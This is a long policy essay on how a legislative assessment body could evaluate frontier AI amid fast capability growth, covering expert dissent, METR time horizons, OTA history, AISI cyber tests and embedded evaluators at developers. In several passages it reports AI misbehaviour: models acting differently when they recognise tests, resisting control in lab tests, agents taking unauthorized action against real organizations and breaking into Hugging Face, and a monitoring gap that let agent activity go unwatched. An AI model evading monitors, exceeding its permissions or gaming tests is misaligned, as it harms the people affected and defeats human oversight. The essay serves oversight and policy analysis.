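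The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026. It covers many more subjects than the 2026 Safety Report, including education, farming, languages and children's rights. The panel concluded that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes. It plans briefs on particular themes and another annual report in time for a meeting of governments in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page.

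Ressa told reporters that the panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This requirement makes the warnings about control more impressive, since people from 37 countries broadly accepted them. But it fits poorly with the other half of the panel's mandate, because excluding findings that lack consensus also excludes much of the disagreement. The panel calls its text a "broad consensus" and says that members need not endorse every point, but it does not say which points they dispute. On elections, it says that experts disagree about whether AI-enabled interference occurred in recent cases, but does not give either side's arguments.

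*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticized the panel for smoothing over its disagreements. It called on the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, show minority positions and the reasons for them, and state its confidence in standard terms. It also asked why catastrophic risks from frontier AI got more attention than the harms and inequalities that existing systems already cause. This is partly a dispute about values, and the panel could have answered it by explaining how it chose its priorities. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel, so the criticism is unlikely to come from hostility to the idea.

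Before the panel began work, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a way to show dissent. Experts would draft the annual report, and a separate advisory council could add footnotes with dissenting opinions or, by a two-thirds vote, change the wording. The footnotes are a good idea. The vote is riskier because the council would exist to give the report political legitimacy, and readers could not easily tell whether the experts or the council had softened a finding.

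The panel also comes close to recommending policy in places. It describes a move from moderating content to regulating the design of AI systems as "the most urgent governance shift required," and calls a UN-based platform for dialogue a promising option. Its members may be right about both, but both statements go beyond reporting findings. The UN also created the panel, so it is not the most neutral judge of a UN platform.

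Agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation, because it partly reflects an overlap in the experts involved. Besides Bengio, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN panel and served as senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report.

### False balance and empty agreement

False balance occurs when a report gives two views equal space although the evidence for one is much stronger. An assessment body is especially prone to it because equal space looks neutral. If 19 of 20 specialists who examined a model thought it could help an amateur attack a power grid, giving each side one paragraph would mislead Congress. The staff should report the numbers, along with how they chose the specialists and why the dissenter disagreed, since the dissenter might be the only one who had worked in a power station.

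The opposite failure is text so cautious that nobody could disagree with it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the China-based World Internet Conference, had contributors from Chinese technology companies and from universities and institutes in several countries. It states that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks are insufficiently understood and that these risks "warrant forward-looking assessment." Both people who consider catastrophe nearly impossible and people who expect it soon could accept this.

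However, the same report calls for specific precautions where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, including tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment, thresholds set in advance, and a way to shut systems down. People with very different views of the danger can evidently support the same precautions. An assessment body could look for such options and report which ones make sense under both high and low estimates of the danger, without endorsing them.

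When experts cannot agree on a figure, the staff should publish a range and explain what it means. "Between 0.1 and 10 percent" might describe one group of experts who are all very unsure, or two confident groups at opposite ends of the range. In the first case, more research might narrow everyone's estimate. In the second, the staff need to find out why each group is so confident. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives words fixed meanings, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent. Staff writing about AI could do the same, but they should also state whether a probability comes from data, a model or somebody's judgment, so that readers don't mistake a guess about extinction for a measurement.

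The staff should also name the questions on which a dispute turns and the evidence that would help to answer them. For the disputes discussed above, they might write:

| Question | Why it matters to legislators | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Does a model help novices make biological weapons more than existing sources do? | It affects whether to concentrate on safeguards in models or on access to materials | Trials in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without a model |
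| Would AI systems resist control in ordinary use as they have in laboratory tests? | It affects how much licensing or shutdown powers could achieve | Records of incidents in real use, and tests that models do not recognize as tests |
| Will new jobs make up for those that AI replaces? | It affects how much help workers will need, and for how long | Hiring and pay in occupations where AI does much of the work, compared with similar occupations where it does little |

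It helps to ask each side in advance what result would change its mind. Skeptics who say before a trial that they would worry if novices with a model succeeded twice as often as those without one will find it harder to dismiss such a result afterward. The worried experts should also have to name a result that would reassure them. An expert who cannot think of any result that would matter may be arguing about values or being stubborn, and legislators would benefit from knowing this.

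Some of this evidence will be hard to get. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere. Tests could therefore confirm the worried experts' fears more easily than ease them. The staff should explain this before the results come in, and estimate how long members would have to wait for better evidence and what could go wrong in the meantime.

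## The length of a study and the speed of AI

Members who wait for better evidence must also wait for somebody to study it and write the report. Full assessments by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reportedly took 18 months to two years, but the Congressional Research Service took that figure from a 1995 newspaper article because it could find no data. In a 1993 review, OTA staff calculated an average of 26 months for a sample of 18 reports. They warned that this number was unreliable because OTA kept imprecise records, some teams started long after the Technology Assessment Board approved a request, and a single request letter sometimes led to a series of reports over many years. GAO prints the start and end dates of the work in the methods section of each assessment, which makes its studies easier to time.

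OTA finished *Exploring the Moon and Mars* in six or seven months, but spent about three years on *Critical Connections*, a broad study of communications technology. OTA warned in the study that unless Congress acted decisively, its chance to make deliberate choices about that technology would "be overtaken by rapid technological advances." The report came out in 1990, a year before the World Wide Web opened to the public. OTA was right about the speed of change, but readers who wanted to know what computer networks could do would soon have needed a newer report.

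### How much AI changes during a study

To estimate how outdated a study will be when it appears, its staff need to know how fast AI is improving. Scores on most tests are a poor guide because they cannot rise above 100 percent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with no fixed maximum. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time a human expert needs for a task that the model is predicted to complete in half of its attempts. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it pays skilled professionals to do most of them and records how long they take. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It measures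 how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model can work by itself.

METR (2026) estimated that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth seems to have been faster in the later years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or one doubling every 4.7 months.

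If a capability doubles every *d* months, then by the time a study of *T* months appears, the capability has grown by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*). The results depend heavily on both numbers:

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week answer | 1.05 times | 1.07 times | 1.10 times |
| Six-month brief | 1.8 times | 2.4 times | 3.3 times |
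| Two-year study | 11 times | 34 times | 116 times |

The 3.5-month column accounts for the large uncertainty in the latest measurements. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since GPT-4 would be about 3.5 months if the true figure were 66 hours, and 5.6 months if it were 5 hours. Growth could also speed up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports METR's November 2026 conclusion that AI development at Anthropic, as measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping.

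Halving the doubling time from 7 months to 3.5 hardly affects a two-week answer, but it makes a two-year study ten times more outdated. Staff starting a long study therefore cannot know how outdated it will be when they finish. A team that began a two-year study in December 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 model, would have seen the longest time horizon of any AI model grow from 40 minutes to 12 hours with ten months of work left.

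METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In January 2026 it had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about the human times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times moved by less than 10 percent. This makes sense, because an error that affects all the models equally cancels out when you compare them. A 10 percent change would still move the two-year figure from 11 to between 9 and 14. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested.

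A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside AI companies show far weaker performance than such charts suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports this. In October 2026 the company's agents completed only 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, although METR had estimated a 12-hour horizon for a model released in February.

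But the same data suggest that progress on real work is also fast. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October, they completed 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours. Since they did better on tasks twice as long, the length of task they could manage at that level of reliability had more than doubled in seven months. Naam points out that at 80 percent reliability, growth inside OpenAI from June to October was much slower than influential forecasts implied. He may be right that the forecasts exaggerate, but a two-year study would still miss a great deal.

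These factors do not measure danger. A model that can manage tasks 11 times as long may be no more dangerous, or it may now be able to carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. The formula also assumes that the staff look at the models only once, at the beginning. If they tested again a month before publishing, the capability figures would be only a month old, but their analysis of the policy options would still rest on what they knew earlier unless they had time to redo it.

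### Legislatures are slow too

Congress often takes longer to act than a short study takes to complete, and sometimes longer than a long one. Eleven bills containing most of the bipartisan AI package cleared the House Science Committee in July 2026, but by mid-September none had reached the floor, according to Saxena. The 269-page draft they were based on would have gone to as many as eight committees if it had been filed as a single bill. Representative Sam Liccardo said he had not yet seen a serious AI bill come to the floor. He and 106 other Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and hold a vote.

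If a committee had requested a six-month brief when the draft appeared in June, it would have been ready for the floor vote that the draft's sponsors hoped for in December. A two-year study would have missed that vote but might be ready for the one on renewal. The draft would override state laws on how companies build AI models, and the override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. A two-year study that began the day the draft became law would be finished a year before that deadline.

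The delay continues after a law passes. Suppose Congress takes a year to act on a study, and the law then needs 18 months to take full effect, as the verification rules in the FRONTIER Act might. A measurement from the start of a two-year study would by then be four and a half years old. If the measured capability doubled every seven months, it would have grown about 210-fold. Replacing the study with a two-week answer would reduce that to about 20-fold, but a law that depended on the original measurement would probably still fail. Faster studies are not enough, because the law also has to keep working as the models change.

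Some dangers might arrive before the study is finished or Congress acts. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said in the autumn of 2026 that there was a reasonable chance of an enormous disaster within six months. Mother Jones calls that timescale an outlier and reports that most people, even in the AI safety community, expect extreme risks to be a few years away. If they are right, a two-year study could be finished in time, but probably only if Congress had already asked for it.

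Old studies can also be useful in an emergency. In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and to the Senate majority leader's office, killing five people and infecting 17 others. Members of Congress wanted to know how easily an attacker could get a biological weapon and what a larger attack would do. The New Republic recounts that at a hearing that November they cited *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction: Assessing the Risks*, which OTA had published in 1993. OTA had estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax, released over Washington in the right weather, could kill up to three million people. It also explained how governments could monitor production of such weapons and the drawbacks of each way of controlling them.

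OTA had closed six years earlier and a good new study would have taken too long, so the quickest reliable answer was one already eight years old. This is only one case, and people remember it because it turned out well. Most of OTA's 750 or so publications never found a new use years later in this way. But the 1993 reviewers also knew of several laws that drew heavily on OTA reports from about five years before Congress passed them.

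### Which answers about AI last

The anthrax figures still held in 2001 because anthrax spores had not become more lethal since 1993. An assessment body could look for similarly lasting findings about AI by separating questions whose answers will soon change from those whose answers should hold for years.

Findings about what models can do go out of date fastest, especially findings that they cannot do something. If the staff find that a model can break into a certain type of network, that stays true until somebody secures the network, but a finding that no model can do it may be disproved by a new model within weeks. The staff should date every statement about what AI cannot do, name the models they tested, and avoid basing a policy option on it. If an option is safe only because models fail at something today, the report should include a warning next to it.

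Explanations of how AI could cause harm usually last longer. Users will be able to remove safeguards from a downloaded model for as long as the safeguards are part of the files they control. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test, however good it is at programming. Researchers described some of these mechanisms years before they saw them in practice, so a careful early account could have become more useful with time. But these explanations can also become outdated. For example, a report may conclude that a lack of laboratory skill is the main obstacle for would-be attackers, but better AI coaching or cheap automated laboratories could make that conclusion obsolete.

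Answers about how to design regulation probably last longest. An inspector paid by the developer it inspects has a reason to be lenient, and this will be as true for the models of 2030 as for today's. Staff can study the problem using decades of experience with auditing company accounts. They can spend a year on such a question with little risk that the answer will be out of date when they finish.

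The numbers in a regulation can become outdated. If developers learned to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, a model as powerful as those the FRONTIER Act was written for could fall below its threshold of 10^26 operations. An assessment could treat that figure as temporary and explain why a threshold based on computing is convenient and how it could fail. That explanation should stay true even if the figure changes. Legislators could let an agency adjust the figure, though members who do not trust the agency might prefer a fixed number with an expiry date.

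A two-year study of "the risks of frontier AI" would mix all these questions together. A legislator who noticed that its chapter on capabilities gave figures for models nobody used any more might reasonably ignore its chapter on inspectors' incentives too.

### Too early and too late

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course fairly easily but doesn't know which effects will be harmful. By the time the harm is obvious, companies have invested in the technology and people have organized their lives around it, so changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was a British royal commission on the motor car in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads.

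Both halves of the dilemma seem to apply to frontier AI at once. Experts still disagree about whether its worst risks are realistic, yet OpenAI told a September 2026 conference that more than a billion people regularly use its products. But AI may be easier to correct than roads and cars. If a company runs a model on its own computers, it can replace the model overnight, while a city takes decades to rebuild its streets. This advantage disappears when a developer publishes the model's files, and it shrinks as hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on a particular model.

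Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, and advised decision makers to prefer choices they could correct easily once they discovered a mistake. An assessment body can apply this without recommending anything, by asking how Congress would learn that each option was wrong and how long it would take to undo. A reporting rule with an expiry date does well on both counts. A licensing agency is a less clear case, because Congress could abolish the agency but could not undo the delays it had already caused. Leaving things as they are is also hard to reverse if a developer publishes a dangerous model in the meantime.

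Another response is to assess a technology while its developers are still making it. David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed this in *Real-Time Technology Assessment* (2002). Researchers would study similar earlier technologies, track the laboratories' work, find out what the public expects and fears, and examine the choices still open to the developers. The developers would hear the results early enough to change their plans, whereas researchers in an ordinary assessment report once, at the end, to people outside the laboratory.

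Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. The report was up to date when it came out, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic has also said that it is giving six METR staff much the same access to its premises and researchers as its own employees have.

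Real-time assessment would suit a legislature less well than a developer. Guston and Sarewitz wanted to influence research decisions, which laboratories make every day, while Congress rarely votes on AI and can act on only a few findings at a time. Assessors who spend years alongside engineers may also come to share the engineers' view of what is dangerous. An assessment body might do better to keep its own staff out of the laboratories and use the embedded researchers' results as evidence.

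### Getting answers out sooner

The obvious remedy is to write something shorter, and OTA also produced background papers, technical memoranda, briefings and testimony. Critics in its early years said it produced too many short analyses, and later critics said it concentrated on long-range studies and neglected what committees needed. Congressional staff told the 1993 reviewers they were frustrated that they could not get a smaller assessment that still included policy options. But an outside expert urged OTA to resist such requests, because each one took people away from long-term questions that nobody else in the government had time to study. Both complaints were fair, and an office limited to 143 employees could not satisfy everyone.

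A short deadline also limits what the staff can find out. METR says that measuring one model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks, even though the tasks already exist. Staff with two weeks to answer a question about AI will have to rely on tests that others have already done, and report it if there are none.

OTA's fast reports suggest that a body can also save time by choosing project leaders who already know something about the subject. *Exploring the Moon and Mars* and *Improving Automobile Fuel Economy* were both quick and good. Experienced OTA project directors with at least some knowledge of the subject led both, and they had done much of the learning before the studies began. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were possible for a similar reason, since its staff had been measuring AI models for years and had only one question about one company.

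The speed of AI is a good argument for a standing team that reads the research, knows the experts and keeps its own records between requests. Such a team could write a six-month brief with much of the depth of a two-year study. A small office cannot keep a team like this for every technology, though. People who have followed a subject for years may also defend what they wrote last time, so someone from outside the team should review its work.

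A standing team could also publish updated editions, as is done for the International AI Safety Report. It might reissue the chapter on capabilities every three months and the rest of the report once a year. With a seven-month doubling time, a capability would grow by about a third between editions of that chapter, compared with 11-fold during a two-year study. Each edition should list what has changed and which policy options look better or worse as a result, because busy members will not compare two versions of a long report.

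METR's time-horizon page includes a dated list of additions and corrections. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements. Quick updates get less outside review, so an assessment body that published them would also make more mistakes and need to correct them as openly as METR does. It might still not keep up with the models. In May 2026 even METR, which specializes in this work, had not yet published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

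Updates keep a report accurate, but they don't help if the committee asked for it too late. Horizon scanning, the regular search for technical developments that may soon need a political decision, could help with that. If a scan leads a committee to request a two-year study a year earlier, the study will be ready a year earlier, just as if the staff had worked twice as fast. But a scan will turn up many developments that come to nothing, and nobody can study them all. Members also have little reason to spend time on a problem that their voters have not heard of. Liccardo said that Congress had waited for documented harm from social media before acting, and was now doing the same with AI.

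### Using AI to speed up the work

Assessment bodies might be able to keep up with AI by using it themselves. CRS tried using it to clear a backlog of bill summaries, mostly for bills that never reach the floor. It tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and less than 3 percent of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*. The CRS director, Karen Donfried, asked the House Administration Committee for another $1.6 million a year for more specialized models that could handle confidential information, and for five data scientists and AI developers.

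This result is discouraging, because summarizing a bill is much easier than assessing a technology. But it is weak evidence about the best models now available. The models changed enormously over the two years of the test, which is also a problem for a two-year technology assessment, and a single pass rate for all six doesn't show whether the newest did better than the oldest. It would also help to know how many first drafts by human analysts would meet the same standards. CRS and the Library of Congress plan further tests in fiscal year 2027 with products including ChatGPT and Claude. They would learn more by reporting the results separately for each model and date.

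Congressional offices are using AI before the results are in. After a summary of one of her amendments reached the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" in it, Representative Anna Paulina Luna said that most staff use AI. If an assessment body is much slower than a chatbot, some staff will ask the chatbot instead and get an answer that nobody has checked.

Germany's TAB has experimented more broadly. It set up a working group on AI tools in the spring of 2024 and hired a data scientist in February 2025. *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* (Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) describes several pilot projects. In one, a form of horizon scanning, a language model running on TAB's own computers searched social media, magazines and newspapers for trends that might deserve a study. Others used specialized chatbots to help researchers get to know a new subject. TAB concluded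 that AI could help in almost every phase of its work, but that the quality of the output varied and the benefit depended heavily on the tool and the task. It has not published figures on how much time the tools save.

Riousset and colleagues worry that the tools could narrow the range of perspectives in a study and make TAB dependent on companies with commercial interests. This is a particular problem for studies of AI regulation. If the staff asked a developer's model to summarize the arguments for licensing that developer, they could not easily tell whether its training had biased the summary. They could compare models from competing companies, but those companies, like experts on a panel, may share an interest. Running an open model locally would keep confidential drafts away from the developers, but that model's training could also have biased it. TAB's guidelines require quality checks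 and clear labeling, and hold the human authors responsible for the text.

Even excellent AI tools would speed up only part of a study. Suppose that reading, analysis and drafting take up half of a two-year study, and that AI makes this work five times as fast. The study would still take more than 14 months, because panel meetings, outside review and waiting for replies take up the other 12. With a seven-month doubling time, the models would have improved about fourfold by the time the study was finished, instead of 11-fold. To finish in six months, an office would also have to give its reviewers less time, or ask them to comment on some chapters while the staff are still writing the rest.

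## Getting evidence and experts from AI developers

Working faster does not help an assessment body that cannot get the evidence. For its study of taggants, OTA could collect bombing statistics from federal agencies, write to police chiefs and search the wreckage of a few cars. But a handful of companies hold much of the decisive evidence about frontier AI, including unreleased models, records of how their staff use AI, safety test results, and details of their security.

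In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Congress learned this because OpenAI chose to publish it. Sometimes even the company lacks the evidence. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that Anthropic at first missed some of the cyber incidents that arose in its own testing. A demand for Anthropic's incident reports at that point would not have revealed them.

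### What a legislature can demand

OTA's statute requires executive agencies to give it information, statistics and technical assistance on request, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also lets agencies lend OTA their staff. The statute has no similar rule for companies, so OTA would need their cooperation or a subpoena from the Technology Assessment Board. Other assessment bodies mostly have weaker powers over companies:

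| Body | What it can demand from government | What it can demand from companies |
|---|---|---|
| OTA | Information from any executive agency | Documents and testimony, if a majority of the Board votes for a subpoena |
| GAO | Agency records | Records that a law, contract or grant entitles it to see |
| OPECST | Documents from state bodies, except on defense and state security | Nothing, unless its parliamentary chamber lends it the powers of a committee of inquiry, for up to six months |
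| TAB and POST | Nothing | Nothing |

If a developer sold an AI system to the Pentagon, GAO could examine records about that contract, but it could not demand the developer's tests of an unreleased model just because a committee was interested in them.

A subpoena would get the Board more evidence, but it has limits. The Board probably could not use one to make a company run a new experiment. Staff would also have to know what to ask for, because a demand for every safety test might bring in millions of pages of logs and a narrow one might miss the important file. The company could fight the subpoena in court until Congress had voted, and its engineers might stop helping with other studies. The power is probably most useful as a reason for companies to cooperate before the Board uses it.

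In Britain, POST can leave it to parliamentary committees to demand evidence from developers. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists the committee's powers to require documents and written evidence and to examine witnesses. But *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the companies behind most of the leading models are headquartered in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law.

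Public questioning can still reveal a lot. On October 13, 2026, that committee heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why they had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The hearings showed that companies apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. An assessment body could prepare the questions for such a hearing and use the answers in its report.

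The ban on running laboratories would not stop OTA from paying a university or company to test AI models. It is less clear whether a few rented servers running a downloaded model would count as a test facility, and Congress should settle this if it revives the office. A good argument for keeping the ban is that a small office of policy analysts would be less prepared to contain AI agents than the UK's AI Security Institute, which specializes in testing AI models. In 2026 the institute disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

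### The government institutes that test models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers. It has no statutory power, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. It often has only a short time to test a model before release, one of its researchers said in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. The government has exempted it from the usual limits on civil service pay, which helps it compete with developers for staff.

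AISI's access also depends on American goodwill. In September 2026 it wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States had access to the Mythos 5.1 model. The same month, news reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). He acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology could not be sure such arrangements would last.

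AISI's American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress has never formally authorized it. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Its director was hired and fired within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. CAISSI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. AISI is exempt from British pay limits, but CAISSI's staff are federal employees with no publicly known equivalent exemption.

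### What AISI found in December 2026

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of the computer network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no route planted by its designers for an attacker to find.

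AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, reported that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login for the network. To succeed, it had to recover a scrambled form of the password for the administrator account that controlled the research systems.

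A run typically took the newer Astra model 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. The network had automated protection, but no security team or AI was responding to the intrusion. It was also small and had no cloud services. A mistake in the router's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization.

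A legislator would want to know whether the models would still have succeeded with the router fixed, a security team on duty, or the safeguards switched on. AISI could find out by rerunning the test under those conditions. An assessment body without access to the unguarded models could only report the published result and its caveats. Getting that access, a suitable network, and people who could build it would be a bigger obstacle than money, since 12 typical runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000.

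It could at least compare AISI's result with other published tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, also reports a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. On one set of tasks, the success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on the easy ones and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category. Two different tests therefore support the finding that Astra is much better at hacking, though Irregular's figures are also a reason not to conclude that it can break into anything.

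### Depending on the executive again

An assessment body could use the institutes' access instead of seeking its own, but this would bring back the dependence on the executive branch that OTA was meant to end. In 1970 Emilio Daddario said that Congress needed a way to get technical information "without having to depend almost solely on the Executive Branch."

CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money. Both could be right, but more money for CAISSI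 would do little for Congress if the agency kept its results private.

The White House finalized a confidential framework for voluntary AI testing in August 2026, and CAISSI plays a role in it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If Congress asked whether voluntary testing is enough and CAISSI answered that it worked well, members would be relying on people with a stake in the program. Senator Bartlett complained about this kind of reliance in 1963.

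A revived OTA would have some protection, because its right to information from executive agencies would cover CAISSI's unpublished results and it could ask to borrow the people who ran the tests. But it could not obtain results of tests that nobody had run, and an administration might withhold some results on grounds of secrecy. Companies that lend their models voluntarily might also object to Congress seeing the results. Congress could partly address these problems by requiring CAISSI to publish its findings, or to give them to committees in confidence where publication would be dangerous.

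The British Parliament has a milder version of the problem, because ministers answer to it directly and AISI publishes much of its work. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants ministers to use AISI's evidence to decide how much risk society should accept, and a separate regulator to enforce the rules. This division is sensible, but MPs who thought ministers had accepted too much risk would be relying mainly on evidence from the ministers' own institute.

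### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed that developers host "embedded assessments." Independent evaluators would work in a developer's offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to that of the developer's own risk assessors. Other industries already have similar arrangements. For example, each American nuclear plant has at least two resident government inspectors.

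In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitored the AI agents it used internally. METR found that changing a single setting could mislabel an agent's activity and make it much less likely to be monitored. It said this flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so outsiders reading Anthropic's public reports could hardly have found it. Anthropic fixed another flaw, which had left some agents unmonitored, within a day of hearing about it.

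That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI also had the right to redact almost any nonpublic information from their report. On-site access therefore does not guarantee that evaluators will see what they need or be able to publish it.

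The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's has promised continuing access. The promises are still voluntary, and the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit the evaluators' access or drop them entirely.

Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every three months. Developers could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely embarrassed them, and evaluators would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Evaluators would take serious concerns to a senior employee and then, if necessary, to the company's board. As the practice matured, they could take the worst unresolved cases to a government body, preferably one that can investigate or require a fix. An assessment body has no such powers, so it would probably learn most from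 the public reports.

A team that followed those reports would have new evidence for legislators several times a year, and committees could invite the evaluators to explain it. But members deciding whether to regulate may most want to see the redacted passages. Congress could require developers to let a few of the assessment body's staff read them in confidence on the company's own computers, as lawyers in patent cases inspect an opponent's source code. The staff could then tell members whether the redactions changed the conclusion.

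Developers might give evaluators less access if Congress had a right to see the results. Charnock and colleagues warn that fear of compelled disclosure could discourage companies from taking part. They cite a court order that made Capital One, a bank, hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. If Congress wants both deep access and the right to see the results, it may have to make the assessments mandatory. Under a voluntary system, companies could avoid the legal risks by refusing to participate, which would leave the most open companies with the greatest exposure.

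### Hiring people who understand the models

An assessment body also needs staff who can tell a good safety test from a weak one. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told the publication Transformer that congressional agencies will not get people at the cutting edge of AI, but can get people who know far more than the average legislator. Such people could compare ways of paying for audits, but would need outside help to judge whether a developer had tried hard enough to make its model misbehave.

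Congress could copy AISI's exemption from pay limits, although members might object to paying an analyst several times their own salary. It could also make more use of fellowships such as TechCongress, which places technologists in members' offices. Critics say many such fellowships have links to the industry. Kosar thinks they do more good than harm, but asks why Congress relies on private money for experts it could hire itself.

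Secondments, in which an employer lends someone to another organization, bring in more recent knowledge. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has fellowships that encourage people in industry to spend a year in the public sector. A year is short for an assessment body, since someone who joined at the start of a two-year study would leave halfway through. People who expect to return to a developer also have a reason not to annoy it. It would be better to have them check technical chapters and train permanent staff than write policy options.

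An assessment body could adapt rules that financial regulators use. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar rule would make an analyst less likely to go easy on a future employer, but it would make recruitment harder. Charnock and colleagues consider it impractical to exclude everyone with past ties to a developer, because so few people have the necessary expertise. An assessment body could instead disclose its analysts' ties, as it would for panelists, and keep analysts off studies that affect companies whose shares they own.

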